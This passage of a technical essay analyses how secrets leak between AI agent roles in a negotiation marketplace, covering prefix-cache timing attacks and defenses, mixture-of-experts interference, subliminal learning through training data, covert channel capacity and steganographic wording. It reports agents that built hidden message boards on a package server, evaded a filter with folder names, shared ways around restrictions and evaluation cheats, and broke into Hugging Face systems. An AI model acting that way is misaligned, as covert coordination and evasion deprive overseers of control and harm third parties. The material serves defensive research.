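
| | Guess in the cache | Guess not in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to compute for the guess | 100 | 1,124 |
| Room left in the step | 1,948 | 924 |
| When the listener finishes | In the same step | One step later |

The attack needs two more requests, one of them to align the steps. On an idle server, the listener's first token arrived about 150 milliseconds later if the guess wasn't in the cache. The advantage was 0.985 to 0.989, even when only one 16-token block matched. In a similar test, timing the reply to the guess itself gave an advantage of only 0.07 for a match of that size. Right and wrong guesses of Buyer's reserve differ by only one block, so an attacker could use listeners to tell them apart when timing the reply to the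 guess would not work.

Other customers' requests make short matches undetectable, but a more elaborate version that uses 20 to 176 requests still worked on longer texts. With recorded traffic at up to half the server's capacity, it detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98.

Delaying only the reply to the guess doesn't help, because the listeners are separate requests. Random delays on every reply would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to reduce the advantage to 0.1. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but its delays apply only to prompts that begin with the sensitive text, so listeners with unrelated text would probably still work.

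In tests of CacheSolidarity, listeners detected the first match with an advantage of about 0.98. The defense's flags leaked almost as much. A victim's request can set a flag, and the flag determines how much of the attacker's next request matches, so the defense adds a storage channel. CacheSolidarity's option to turn protection off when hits and misses take similar times also looks risky, because listeners can still detect a match when the timing of the guess itself no longer reveals it.

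Sun and Xiao also prove a limit for any defense of this kind. Suppose the provider allows an advantage of at most ε. The average benefit that a customer within the usual rate limits gets from a text sent by k other accounts is then at most

R × k × ε,

where R is the range of possible benefits. With waits of up to 10 seconds, five other accounts and ε = 0.01, sharing can shorten the customer's average wait by at most 0.5 seconds. If ε = 0, it can't shorten the wait at all, and only the provider benefits. Their advice is to use salts and let the party that knows who should be separated choose them. For Buyer and Seller, that is the marketplace.

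### Testing commercial services

All these attacks ran on the researchers' own servers, whereas a large provider spreads requests over many machines. For *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao therefore tested three commercial services. They sent a request with either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, and tried to tell which it was from the timing of that request and of another sent just after it:

| Service | Advantage from the request itself | Advantage from the next request |
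|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 |

The values in the last column are no different from noise. A prompt of about 100,000 tokens adds more work than the cache matches considered would save, so listeners probably couldn't detect those matches either. This holds only for the routes and times tested, but it suggests that protecting only the reply to the guess may be enough on such services.

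Isonomy uses the shared cache but holds every reply, even within an account, until the request would have been ready without a cache match. This time is hard to determine because the gateway tends to send a request to a machine that already has its text cached, so without the match the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy therefore determines which queue the request would have joined and uses the delay there.

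The system has two modes. Prediction mode estimates the delay from the queue and adds a random margin. Execution mode reserves the match's place in the queue and fills it with other customers' work, or with dummy tokens if no suitable work is waiting.

The security definition limits the total variation distance between the release times of a hit and a miss to ε. In prediction mode, the proof assumes that the prediction errors are estimated accurately and that a hit is ready before the earliest possible release time. In execution mode, ε is at most the chance that a hit is ready too late, plus any difference between the finishing times of the reserved work and a real miss. The definition does not cover effects on other people's requests, small changes in the output or physical side effects. Token counts and bills are the same as they would be without the match.

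In tests on up to eight GPUs, the estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. Sun and Xiao also ran a substitution test on execution mode's scheduler, with and without a match. When the reserved places held only dummy tokens, all 12,673 scenarios agreed. When they held other customers' work, the protected request's timing differed in 28 of 9,673 scenarios.

The three defenses cost less than isolation in their developers' tests, apart from Isonomy's execution mode:

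| Defense | Compared with isolation | Compared with unprotected sharing |
|---|---|---|
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% shorter waits than isolation by user | Within 5–10% on average |
| Mirage | About 1.6 times the throughput of isolation by customer under heavy load | Median wait within 1.5% for public text; 418 instead of 151 ms for a sensitive text under attack |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 98% of unprotected throughput, against 80–95% for isolation by account | Replies with a match wait 340 ms longer on average |
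| Isonomy, execution mode | 1.07 to 1.26 times the throughput of no reuse, but less than isolation by account | 48–73% of the throughput when most replies must start within 1.5 seconds |

Salts are simpler for the marketplace than any of these defenses, and they don't depend on estimates of waiting times. The more elaborate defenses make sense for a provider whose customers have a lot of text in common.

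### When requests compete for experts

Servers process tokens from many requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. In most models, the batch affects when a reply arrives but shouldn't affect its content. Mixture-of-experts models that limit the number of tokens per expert are an exception, because once an expert reaches its limit, other tokens routed to it may skip it.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed that one request can change another's output this way. They ran Mixtral-8x7B on eight prompts of 12 tokens each and limited every expert to 38 of the 96 tokens. Seven prompts belonged to the attacker, and the last was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". After 60 rounds of random changes, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

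The experiment was deliberately easy for the attacker, who controlled the rest of the batch and its order. Hayes and colleagues had also added a limit on how many tokens each expert could take. By default, Mixtral has no such limit and wasn't vulnerable, and the attack failed once each expert could take half the tokens in the batch. A later attack from 2024 went further and read a victim's prompt, but the attacker had to know the model's weights and control the victim's batch.

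That later attack used expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects the tokens it will process. This balances the work perfectly but lets later tokens affect earlier ones, because a later token can take an earlier one's place. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, estimated how much information this can carry. If each token uses K of N experts on average and R = K/N, one layer can leak more than

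K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token.

With 16 experts and two per token, the routing could carry 2 × log₂ 7 ≈ 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. This estimate of capacity does not show how much a trained model actually reveals.

If the marketplace kept all roles in one context, Buyer's private text could affect earlier public tokens this way whenever the server processed the whole context at once, even with an attention mask. But later tokens can't change earlier ones while the model is writing, because the earlier ones are already in the cache.

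Letting each token select its own experts avoids both problems if the experts have no capacity limit. Wang and colleagues balance the load by adjusting each expert's score after every training step, using only earlier batches, so future tokens don't affect routing. However, customers of a closed model usually can't check which routing it uses or whether its experts have limits.

Even with safe routing, the choice of experts can affect timing. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Isonomy's execution mode initially exposed matches with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 because the dummy tokens used different experts from the text they replaced. Repeating the matched text as dummy tokens reduced the advantage to at most 0.034.

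### Rounding that depends on the batch

Batching can also change a reply through rounding, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how many tokens it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, so a customer who repeats a request may see the output change when the server gets busier. Researchers have used the numerical output of a shared batch to learn about other people's requests.

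In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, low-level GPU programs that keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. They provide the exact reproducibility that Russinovich's proof requires, but they aren't yet standard. Sun and Xiao had to assume such kernels in one of their proofs because vLLM 0.26, the version they used, lacks them. The time a request takes can still vary between batches with these kernels, so they don't affect the attack with listeners.

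### Delays and token counts

Buyer's hidden text takes longer to write than to read. At the speed Sun and Xiao measured, reading 400 extra tokens takes about 27 milliseconds. Writing them at 50 tokens per second takes 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for a plan of 100 tokens. Seller's user could detect that 6-second difference with an ordinary watch. If the orchestrator shows public text as the model writes it, the delay before the first word roughly equals the time Buyer spent on its private plan.

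The tests of commercial services confirm that the length of hidden text affects the time to first token there too. In every run with prompts of at least 98,000 tokens, a request's own time to first token revealed the long prompt with an advantage of at least 0.76. A scratchpad of a few hundred tokens would be much harder to detect from reading time alone.

An attacker who can watch network traffic doesn't need an account. Encryption hides the text of a reply but not the timing of its packets, and usually not their size. Researchers have built attacks that use each of these signals. A network observer who knows which connection belongs to Buyer could time Buyer's hidden planning the same way Seller's user could.

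Token counts reveal the exact length, but the marketplace can charge a fixed price per turn and keep the provider's counts private.

Hiding the delay slows every turn. With a limit of 1,000 private tokens at 50 tokens per second, the orchestrator would have to hold each reply for a little over 20 seconds. If a slow server misses the deadline, the late reply again reveals something about the length. An older technique, predictive mitigation, sets a schedule from public information and lengthens it after each missed deadline. This limits the total bits leaked over a long run, but as Sun and Xiao point out, it doesn't protect any particular bit.

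### Messages on a package server

In 2026, agents at OpenAI built a storage channel without being asked to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company trained and tested agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most of the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server so that they could install software.

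On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Agents with other tasks found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used shared credentials the company had given them and didn't exploit any vulnerability. In a shared resource matrix, uploading a file would have an M under the server's contents and listing the files would have an R.

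In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs and rebuilt the server, which erased the board. On July 8, agents started a second board by putting messages in folder names, through a server function that required no login. A filter that examined only file contents would have missed these messages. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the incident independently, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the second board. They exchanged ways around the restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported another case where OpenAI's agents used a wiki site to share tips on cheating in evaluations.

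Fairoze and colleagues made an assistant leak Social Security numbers using a code they supplied, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out their own way to communicate. OpenAI believes this behavior generalized from training on tasks where agents are allowed to work together, and says it often began when an agent left a note for itself.

These agents had reasons to help one another, while Buyer gains nothing by telling Seller its reserve. The risk for the marketplace is greater between negotiations. For example, the Buyers of two customers could use the shared database of past sales to leave each other notes about the same Seller. Giving each role a read-only copy would remove that channel.

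### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a small operating system kernel with an unusually complete security proof. In 2013, its developers finished a machine-checked proof about how information flows between partitions, which are isolated groups of programs. If the system is set up correctly, one partition can't affect another through any storage the kernel controls, except along paths that the policy permits. The property is a form of the intransitive noninterference that Rushby studied, and the proof applies to the kernel's C code.

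Even this proof wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's message board. The sandboxes needed access to the package server, so the policy would have allowed each one to exchange data with it. The kernel can enforce that policy perfectly while the server relays messages from one sandbox to another. To rule that out, someone would also have to prove that the server keeps its clients' data separate.

The seL4 proof doesn't cover timing channels, so a program can slow another down by filling the processor's cache without violating the theorem. seL4's developers later proposed "time protection", which divides shared hardware between partitions or clears it when the processor switches partitions. Salts similarly divide a prefix cache, and somebody could prove that a serving program never reuses an entry across salts. Proofs about waiting times need stronger assumptions. Sun and Xiao, for instance, assume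 that a step's duration depends only on the number and arrangement of its tokens, plus noise unrelated to cached content. Their measurements show that this is only approximately true, because a GPU can run faster after being idle.

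## What passes between roles through shared weights

All three roles also use the same weights. If the operator never trains the model on its negotiations, the weights stay constant and can't carry a message from Buyer to Seller. If the operator trains on logs that include scratchpads, the weights become a storage channel that outlasts the conversation.

### Frozen weights

Frozen weights, W, are the same whatever the reserve is, so the noninterference condition for Seller becomes

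P(v | h, r, W) = P(v | h, r′, W).

If the orchestrator leaves Buyer's scratchpad out of Seller's prompt, the model computes the same probabilities for Seller whether the reserve is 7350 or 4200. This is true whatever W contains, so identical weights don't break noninterference.

Shared weights can matter once Buyer is allowed to speak, because some readers may learn more than others from a permitted sentence. Suppose the model says "Hello" 90% of the time when the reserve is high and 10% of the time when it is low. A reader who knows this pattern learns about 0.53 bits from one greeting. An outsider who thinks the opposite pattern is equally likely learns nothing about the reserve, even after a hundred greetings.

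Mutual information, the usual measure of how much a message reveals, is 0.53 bits in both cases because it ignores the reader's abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that includes them. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules a reader can use, and let H𝒱 be the lowest average uncertainty those rules can achieve. The usable information that a message X gives about a secret Y is

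I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y | X).

An encrypted message, for example, may determine the original text but give almost no usable information to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, the greeting gives 0.53 bits of usable information to a reader whose rules include the right habit, and none to a reader whose rules all ignore greetings.

Seller's user can find the right rule by running the same model in Buyer's role with invented reserves, much as Fairoze and colleagues did to train their decoders. Seller can't run such experiments during its turn. It might still interpret a phrase the way Buyer uses it, because both roles learned language from the same data, but how much this would help in a negotiation is an open question.

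There is better evidence that models share habits of expression. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and found that each model repeats itself and different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline made the comparison too easy. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, but some remains after allowing for that. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that separate models can often coordinate without communicating, and do so better within one model family. None of these experiments tested whether one role can read another's secret.

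Shared habits don't increase the maximum information a message can carry. Schroeder de Witt compares them to a codebook that both sides already have, and notes that capacity limits already account for any code. A four-digit bid still carries at most 13.3 bits, although roles with shared conventions may choose the most damaging bits to send. Rounding the reserve before Buyer sees it works equally well whether or not the roles share habits.

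Shared weights change how to test for leaks. A human reviewer or a different model may miss a habit that a reader with the same weights would recognize, so an auditor should train the decoder on messages from the model that plays Buyer.

### When the operator trains on scratchpads

Suppose the operator trains the model every month on the previous month's negotiations, including the scratchpads. When Buyer's user returns, Seller might ask for 7300 without having seen the old scratchpad. Separate prompts, attention masks and salts don't prevent this, because Seller's prompt contains nothing forbidden.

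Deleting reserves and other secrets from the logs before training reduces the risk that the model memorizes them, but research on *subliminal learning* shows that filtered text can still transmit traits of the model that wrote it.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models:

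1. A model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love an animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything except such numbers and separators.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples without the teacher's instruction.
4. The experimenters ask the student about its favorite animal, using 50 different questions 100 times each.

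Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it did so in up to 50.4%.

The experiment applies a substitution test to training. The tester changes the teacher's preference, keeps the visible subject of the data the same, and looks for a difference in a model trained on that data but never shown the preference.

Nief and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable component called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines its size. Results depended strongly on the rank and on whether the opening instructions were the same in training and testing. The table shows the best result at any rank for different instructions:

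| Instructions during training | Instructions during testing | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 13.1% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |

An operator should test the model with each role's real instructions to find out what training on scratchpads has changed. A test with a generic prompt could miss a behavior that appears only when the prompt includes "You are Buyer".

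### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

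ηJᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction. It equals η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative and is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs at all, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's weights have changed by Δ = (3, 1), and the only output is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's output has then risen by 2. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.2, −0.2). The second weight has moved the wrong way, but the step still points partly towards the teacher, because its dot product with Δ is positive (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4). If Δ were (2, 2), the teacher's output would be unchanged and the student would learn nothing. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because the difference between their outputs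 then reflects the different starting points as well as the trait.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, so it doesn't guarantee that a whole training run goes the same way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to longer training. Part of each update still points towards the teacher's task, but other terms also appear, and the proof can't guarantee that they help.

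The effect did last in a small experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026). The experiment used a network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This would be a good defense, but it requires knowing in advance which trait to block.

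*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete explanation for language models. An instruction to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's hidden states, and the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why transfer between them is weak. Blank and colleagues also note that the effect occurs with code and written reasoning, and a scratchpad consists largely of written reasoning.

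*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that teacher and student must have the same initial weights, meaning the random numbers a model has before any training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that this isn't necessary. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. With small Pythia models, the results were:

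| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is usually tiny between models that don't share a starting point, although the largest gain in the last row was 61 points. The marketplace belongs in the first row if the operator trains the same model that wrote the scratchpads.

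Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in a small model when training changed all the weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is just an artifact of adapters.

Scrambling the data isn't a reliable remedy either. Earlier studies found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number first, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

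Filtering is even less effective if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, a common way to train a cheaper model. In these experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the probabilities for each next token. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. Students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage with this method.

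### What this means for Buyer

These experiments show that training can transmit a general tendency through text that doesn't mention it. The teacher's love of wolves influenced all 10,000 examples, whereas Buyer's reserve of 7350 may influence only a few messages in one negotiation. A user's lasting habit, such as always accepting an offer within 5% of the limit, seems more likely to transfer than the reserve, especially if the operator trains a separate model on that user's logs. The experiments tested neither case.

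These results also don't show that Seller can recognize a hidden trait by reading Buyer's messages. The student acquired its preference because training changed its weights, but Seller's weights stay fixed while it reads. Showing a leak during the negotiation would therefore take a separate substitution test.

### Keeping training data separate

The simplest protection is to exclude scratchpads from every part of training, including rewards and data selection. If the operator rewards the model for buying well below the reserve, the reserve affects the weights even though its digits never appear in the training text. The same problem arises if the operator keeps only negotiations that ended close to the reserve.

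Training data that excludes scratchpads still includes Buyer's messages, which depend on its reserve and which only the participants were allowed to read. Training on them could pass information to other customers. A stricter operator would train only on data that everyone may see, but the model would then learn less about negotiating.

Another option is to give each role its own adapter. The original weights stay frozen, Buyer's scratchpads train only Buyer's adapter, and the server never uses that adapter for Seller. However, if all customers' Buyers share one adapter, one customer's data can influence another's Buyer. Preventing that requires a separate adapter for each role of each customer, which means 3,000 adapters for 1,000 customers with three roles each.

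Separate adapters also stop roles from learning from data they are both allowed to use. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) address this by dividing the training data into domains with separate access rules and training one module, usually an adapter, on each. For each request, the program selects a few relevant modules from those the user may access and combines their predictions.

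Their guarantee is noninterference for training data. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that agree on every domain in a user's access policy a. For every prompt x, the models trained on D and D′ must satisfy

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x),

where each side is the full probability distribution over outputs. For the marketplace, D could contain a Buyer scratchpad with 7350 and D′ the same scratchpad with 4200. If Seller may not access that domain, its probabilities must be identical.

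Even when the modules are kept apart, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model could reveal something about a forbidden domain through its choice of experts, because the part that selects them learns from all the training data. Tiwari and colleagues instead choose modules by comparing the prompt with summaries of the permitted domains only, and they calculate each module's weight without using forbidden data.

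They measured the cost with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The tests used GPT-2 with 50 Reddit forums as domains, and OPT, another older model, with 79 code repositories:

| Training | Reduction in perplexity, Reddit | Reduction in perplexity, code |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 0% (baseline) | 0% (baseline) |
| Modules, with access to one domain | 11.5% | – |
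| Modules, with access to all domains | 38% | 44–62% |
| One model trained on everything, without protection | 48% | About 75% |

The modules therefore gave most of the benefit of unrestricted training to users with broad access, but much less to users with narrow access. Replies took at most 1.9% longer if the selected modules ran in parallel, which requires extra hardware. Merging the modules first avoids running several at once, but then the reduction on Reddit was only 29%. Both models are very small by current standards, so these figures may not apply to a modern negotiating model.

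The guarantee also depends on correct labels, including those on model-written text. Suppose the operator uses Buyer's adapter to generate practice negotiations, removes all prices and trains Seller's adapter on the result. If the operator labels that text as Seller's data, changing Buyer's scratchpads also changes the data in a domain Seller may access, and the guarantee no longer applies. Removing the prices doesn't solve this, because subliminal learning can transmit information through text that seems unrelated to it. Generated text should keep the restrictions on its prompt and on all the data used to train the model that wrote it.

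Giving each of millions of customers a separate module would be too expensive. For such cases, Tiwari and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. It still permits a small leak for everyone, and the limit weakens when it must protect many related records together, such as all of one user's negotiations.

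## How much the remaining channels carry and how to limit them

Even a well-built marketplace leaves some channels open, because Buyer has to send messages and each message takes time to write. Information theory gives an upper limit on how much information such a channel can carry.

Let X be the signal a sender chooses and Y what the receiver observes. The mutual information I(X; Y) depends on how often the sender uses each signal, and the channel's capacity is the highest value the sender can reach by changing those frequencies:

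C = max I(X; Y).

Capacity measures the most that any sender could leak, so an ordinary model may leak much less. Buyer's habit of saying "Hello" mostly when its reserve is high reveals 0.53 bits per greeting. The capacity is 1 bit per greeting because Buyer could choose between the two greetings without errors.

Millen proved in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) that noninterference makes the information flow zero, provided the sender's inputs are independent of the other users' inputs. Zero flow doesn't imply noninterference, however. In his example, a machine has two states and switches between them whenever any user enters a command. User X interferes with user Y, because each command from X changes what Y sees. But if the other users are equally likely to enter an even or an odd number of commands, and Y can't tell which, Y learns nothing about X. If the number is even with probability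 0.9, the capacity is 0.53 bits per observation. A capacity estimate therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the other users.

### Two estimates for one channel

The National Computer Security Center's guide assumes the worst case, in which only the sender and receiver are active and synchronizing takes no time. One of its examples is the inode table of Secure Xenix, which holds a record for each file in use. The sender makes sure the table is full to send a 1 and leaves room to send a 0. The receiver then tries to open a file, and the attempt fails if the table is full.

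On the computer in the example, opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2, and switching between the two processes takes 3. Each bit needs two switches:

| Table before | Bit sent | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | The receiver fails to open a file | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it | 18.2 ms |
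| Not full | 1 | The sender opens a file; the receiver fails to open one | 30 ms |

Tsai and Gligor's formula assumes that all four cases are equally common:

B = b / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs).

Here b is the number of bits per signal, T_r and T_s are the average times to read and set the table, and T_cs is the time for one switch. The total is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.28 bits per second.

Millen's method instead counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Let F(t) be the number of messages that take exactly t milliseconds when the table starts full, and N(t) the number when it starts with room. Each message begins with a 0 or a 1, so

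F(t) = F(t − 18) + N(t − 18.4)

N(t) = N(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30).

For long messages, both numbers grow in proportion to xᵗ. Substituting this into the equations gives

(1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴.

The largest solution is x ≈ 1.0336, so the capacity is log₂ x ≈ 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. At that rate, sending the buyer's reserve would take 0.28 seconds. This capacity is slightly higher than Tsai and Gligor's result because a good code uses the slow 30-millisecond signal less often.

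The difference grows when some signals are much slower than others. For the directory-deletion channel, the guide lists 180 milliseconds for a successful attempt and apparently 3,020 for a failed one. Tsai and Gligor's formula gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide prints 0.512 for Millen's method, but this must be a mistake, because a channel's capacity can't be lower than the rate of one way of using it. Solving Millen's equations with the same timings gives about 0.74.

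The method also works for Buyer's delays. If a short private plan takes 2 seconds, a long one takes 8, and nothing else takes any time, the delays can carry up to 0.23 bits per second.

### Bits per second or bits per secret

The Defense Department's criteria came with guidelines that depend on a channel's maximum rate:

| Maximum rate | What to do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Ignore the channel |
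| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, otherwise audit its use |
| Above 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, otherwise reduce it to 1 bit per second where possible and audit its use |

The guide says that no specific policy justifies these numbers. In one of its examples, a system creates a new 64-bit encryption key for every eight-hour login session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes, so an attacker could use it for most of the session. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that leaking a key would take longer than the session.

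The guide's opposite example is a collection of 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, with about 2.1 million bits per image. A channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks one image in about three and a half minutes, or less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. The guide considers the threat negligible because an audit would very probably detect a channel that had to run for so long.

The buyer's reserve is much more like the key. If a turn takes 20 seconds, a channel carrying 0.1 bits per second leaks 2 bits per turn and reveals the whole reserve in seven turns. At 1 bit per second, the guidelines' highest target rate, the channel reveals it in one turn.

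The orchestrator can also meet a limit per second by slowing down turns, without reducing how much each turn leaks. If it stretches every turn to 200 seconds, a channel of 2 bits per turn falls to 0.01 bits per second, which is low enough to ignore under the old rules, but Seller still learns the reserve after seven turns.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe an extreme case, a channel that sends one bit per use without errors but takes twice as long for each use as for the one before (1 clock tick, then 2, then 4). As the message gets longer, the average rate approaches zero, so the channel's capacity in bits per tick is zero. Yet it can send 4 bits in 15 ticks. With one-millisecond ticks, it could send Buyer's reserve in 16.4 seconds.

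They therefore propose a small message criterion in addition to capacity. It sets the length of secret message the owner will tolerate leaking, within what time and with what accuracy. For Buyer, the criterion might be that no observer may learn more than 4 bits about the reserve before the sale, even with some errors. Accuracy matters because an approximate reserve is nearly as useful to Seller as the exact one.

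This means giving each secret a budget in bits. The reserve's budget has to cover every channel that could carry it, since Buyer could send some bits through its bids, some through its delays and some through the length of its notes. If several Sellers might compare what they have learned, the budget also has to cover all their negotiations. The old criteria didn't require evaluators to add channels together, although the guide recommends it when analyzing a particular threat.

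Counting the possible outcomes of a whole negotiation is better than adding up the bits for each turn. If Seller makes up to 20 binding offers and Buyer can only accept or refuse each one, there are 21 possible outcomes, because the first acceptance ends the negotiation. The outcome therefore reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, while counting one bit per answer would give 20.

### Why free wording always leaves a channel

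Buyer's choice between yes and no has to depend on its reserve, and Buyer can make its wording depend on the reserve too, though it doesn't need to. If ten sentences all mean "no", the choice among them can carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, enough to reveal the reserve's first digit. The wording has zero capacity only if a single sentence is available, or if a person or program without access to the reserve chooses the sentence. A rule about the content of messages can't reduce the capacity to zero, because all ten sentences have the same content.

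Secrets also unintentionally affect models' wording, which is how Fairoze and colleagues recovered hidden numbers from unrelated replies. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found the same effect in stories. They gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of each model then had to pick which of two stories was written with a particular secret word.

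No story contained its secret word, but for five of the models the reader was right 64 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reader was right 42% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These stories also carried information, because a reader who reversed every answer would do better than chance.

A stricter instruction to avoid everything associated with the secret word led most models to write about its opposite. When the word was "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and then drives too fast. For six of the seven models, the reader was right only 9 to 30% of the time, so reversing its answers would make them right 70 to 91% of the time.

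Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, because models often told the same joke whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke for 11 of the 15 secret words. Buyer's messages may be closer to these jokes than to stories, since most are short and follow a pattern. However, Holtzman and West didn't test prices or negotiations, and a tendency to repeat messages doesn't guarantee that they leak nothing.

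### Limiting what the words can carry

The methods for limiting wording differ in what they leave open. Here is what each does to Buyer's ten ways of refusing:

| Method | Most that the wording can reveal |
|---|---|
| No limit | 3.3 bits per refusal |
| One fixed sentence | 0 bits |
| Another model writes the refusal, knowing only that the answer is no | 0 bits |
| Another model rewrites Buyer's own sentence | Up to 3.3 bits per refusal; how much survives is unknown |
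| The program replaces half of the refusals with a random one of the ten | 0.9 bits per refusal |
| A budget of 4 bits, with fixed sentences after that | 4 bits in the whole negotiation |

**Fixed messages.** *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fixed format helps limit leaks. A small model, the sender, reads an incident record and tells a receiver which of 16 routes to use. To leak a private bit, the sender generates up to 16 ordinary messages and sends the first one that encodes the bit. A decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

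The defense reads the route from the message and sends a standard text for that route instead. The receiver makes the same decisions as before, but the private bit can now affect only which route the receiver gets. Pandey and colleagues proved that the remaining leak is at most twice the rate of routing errors if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every correct route. In their test, this was 0.028 bits. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

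For Buyer, the program would keep the price and the answer and discard everything else. But Buyer's price depends on its reserve, so the price needs a separate limit, such as showing Buyer only a rounded reserve. Buyer would also be unable to argue, and a fixed list can't cover every question about a used car.

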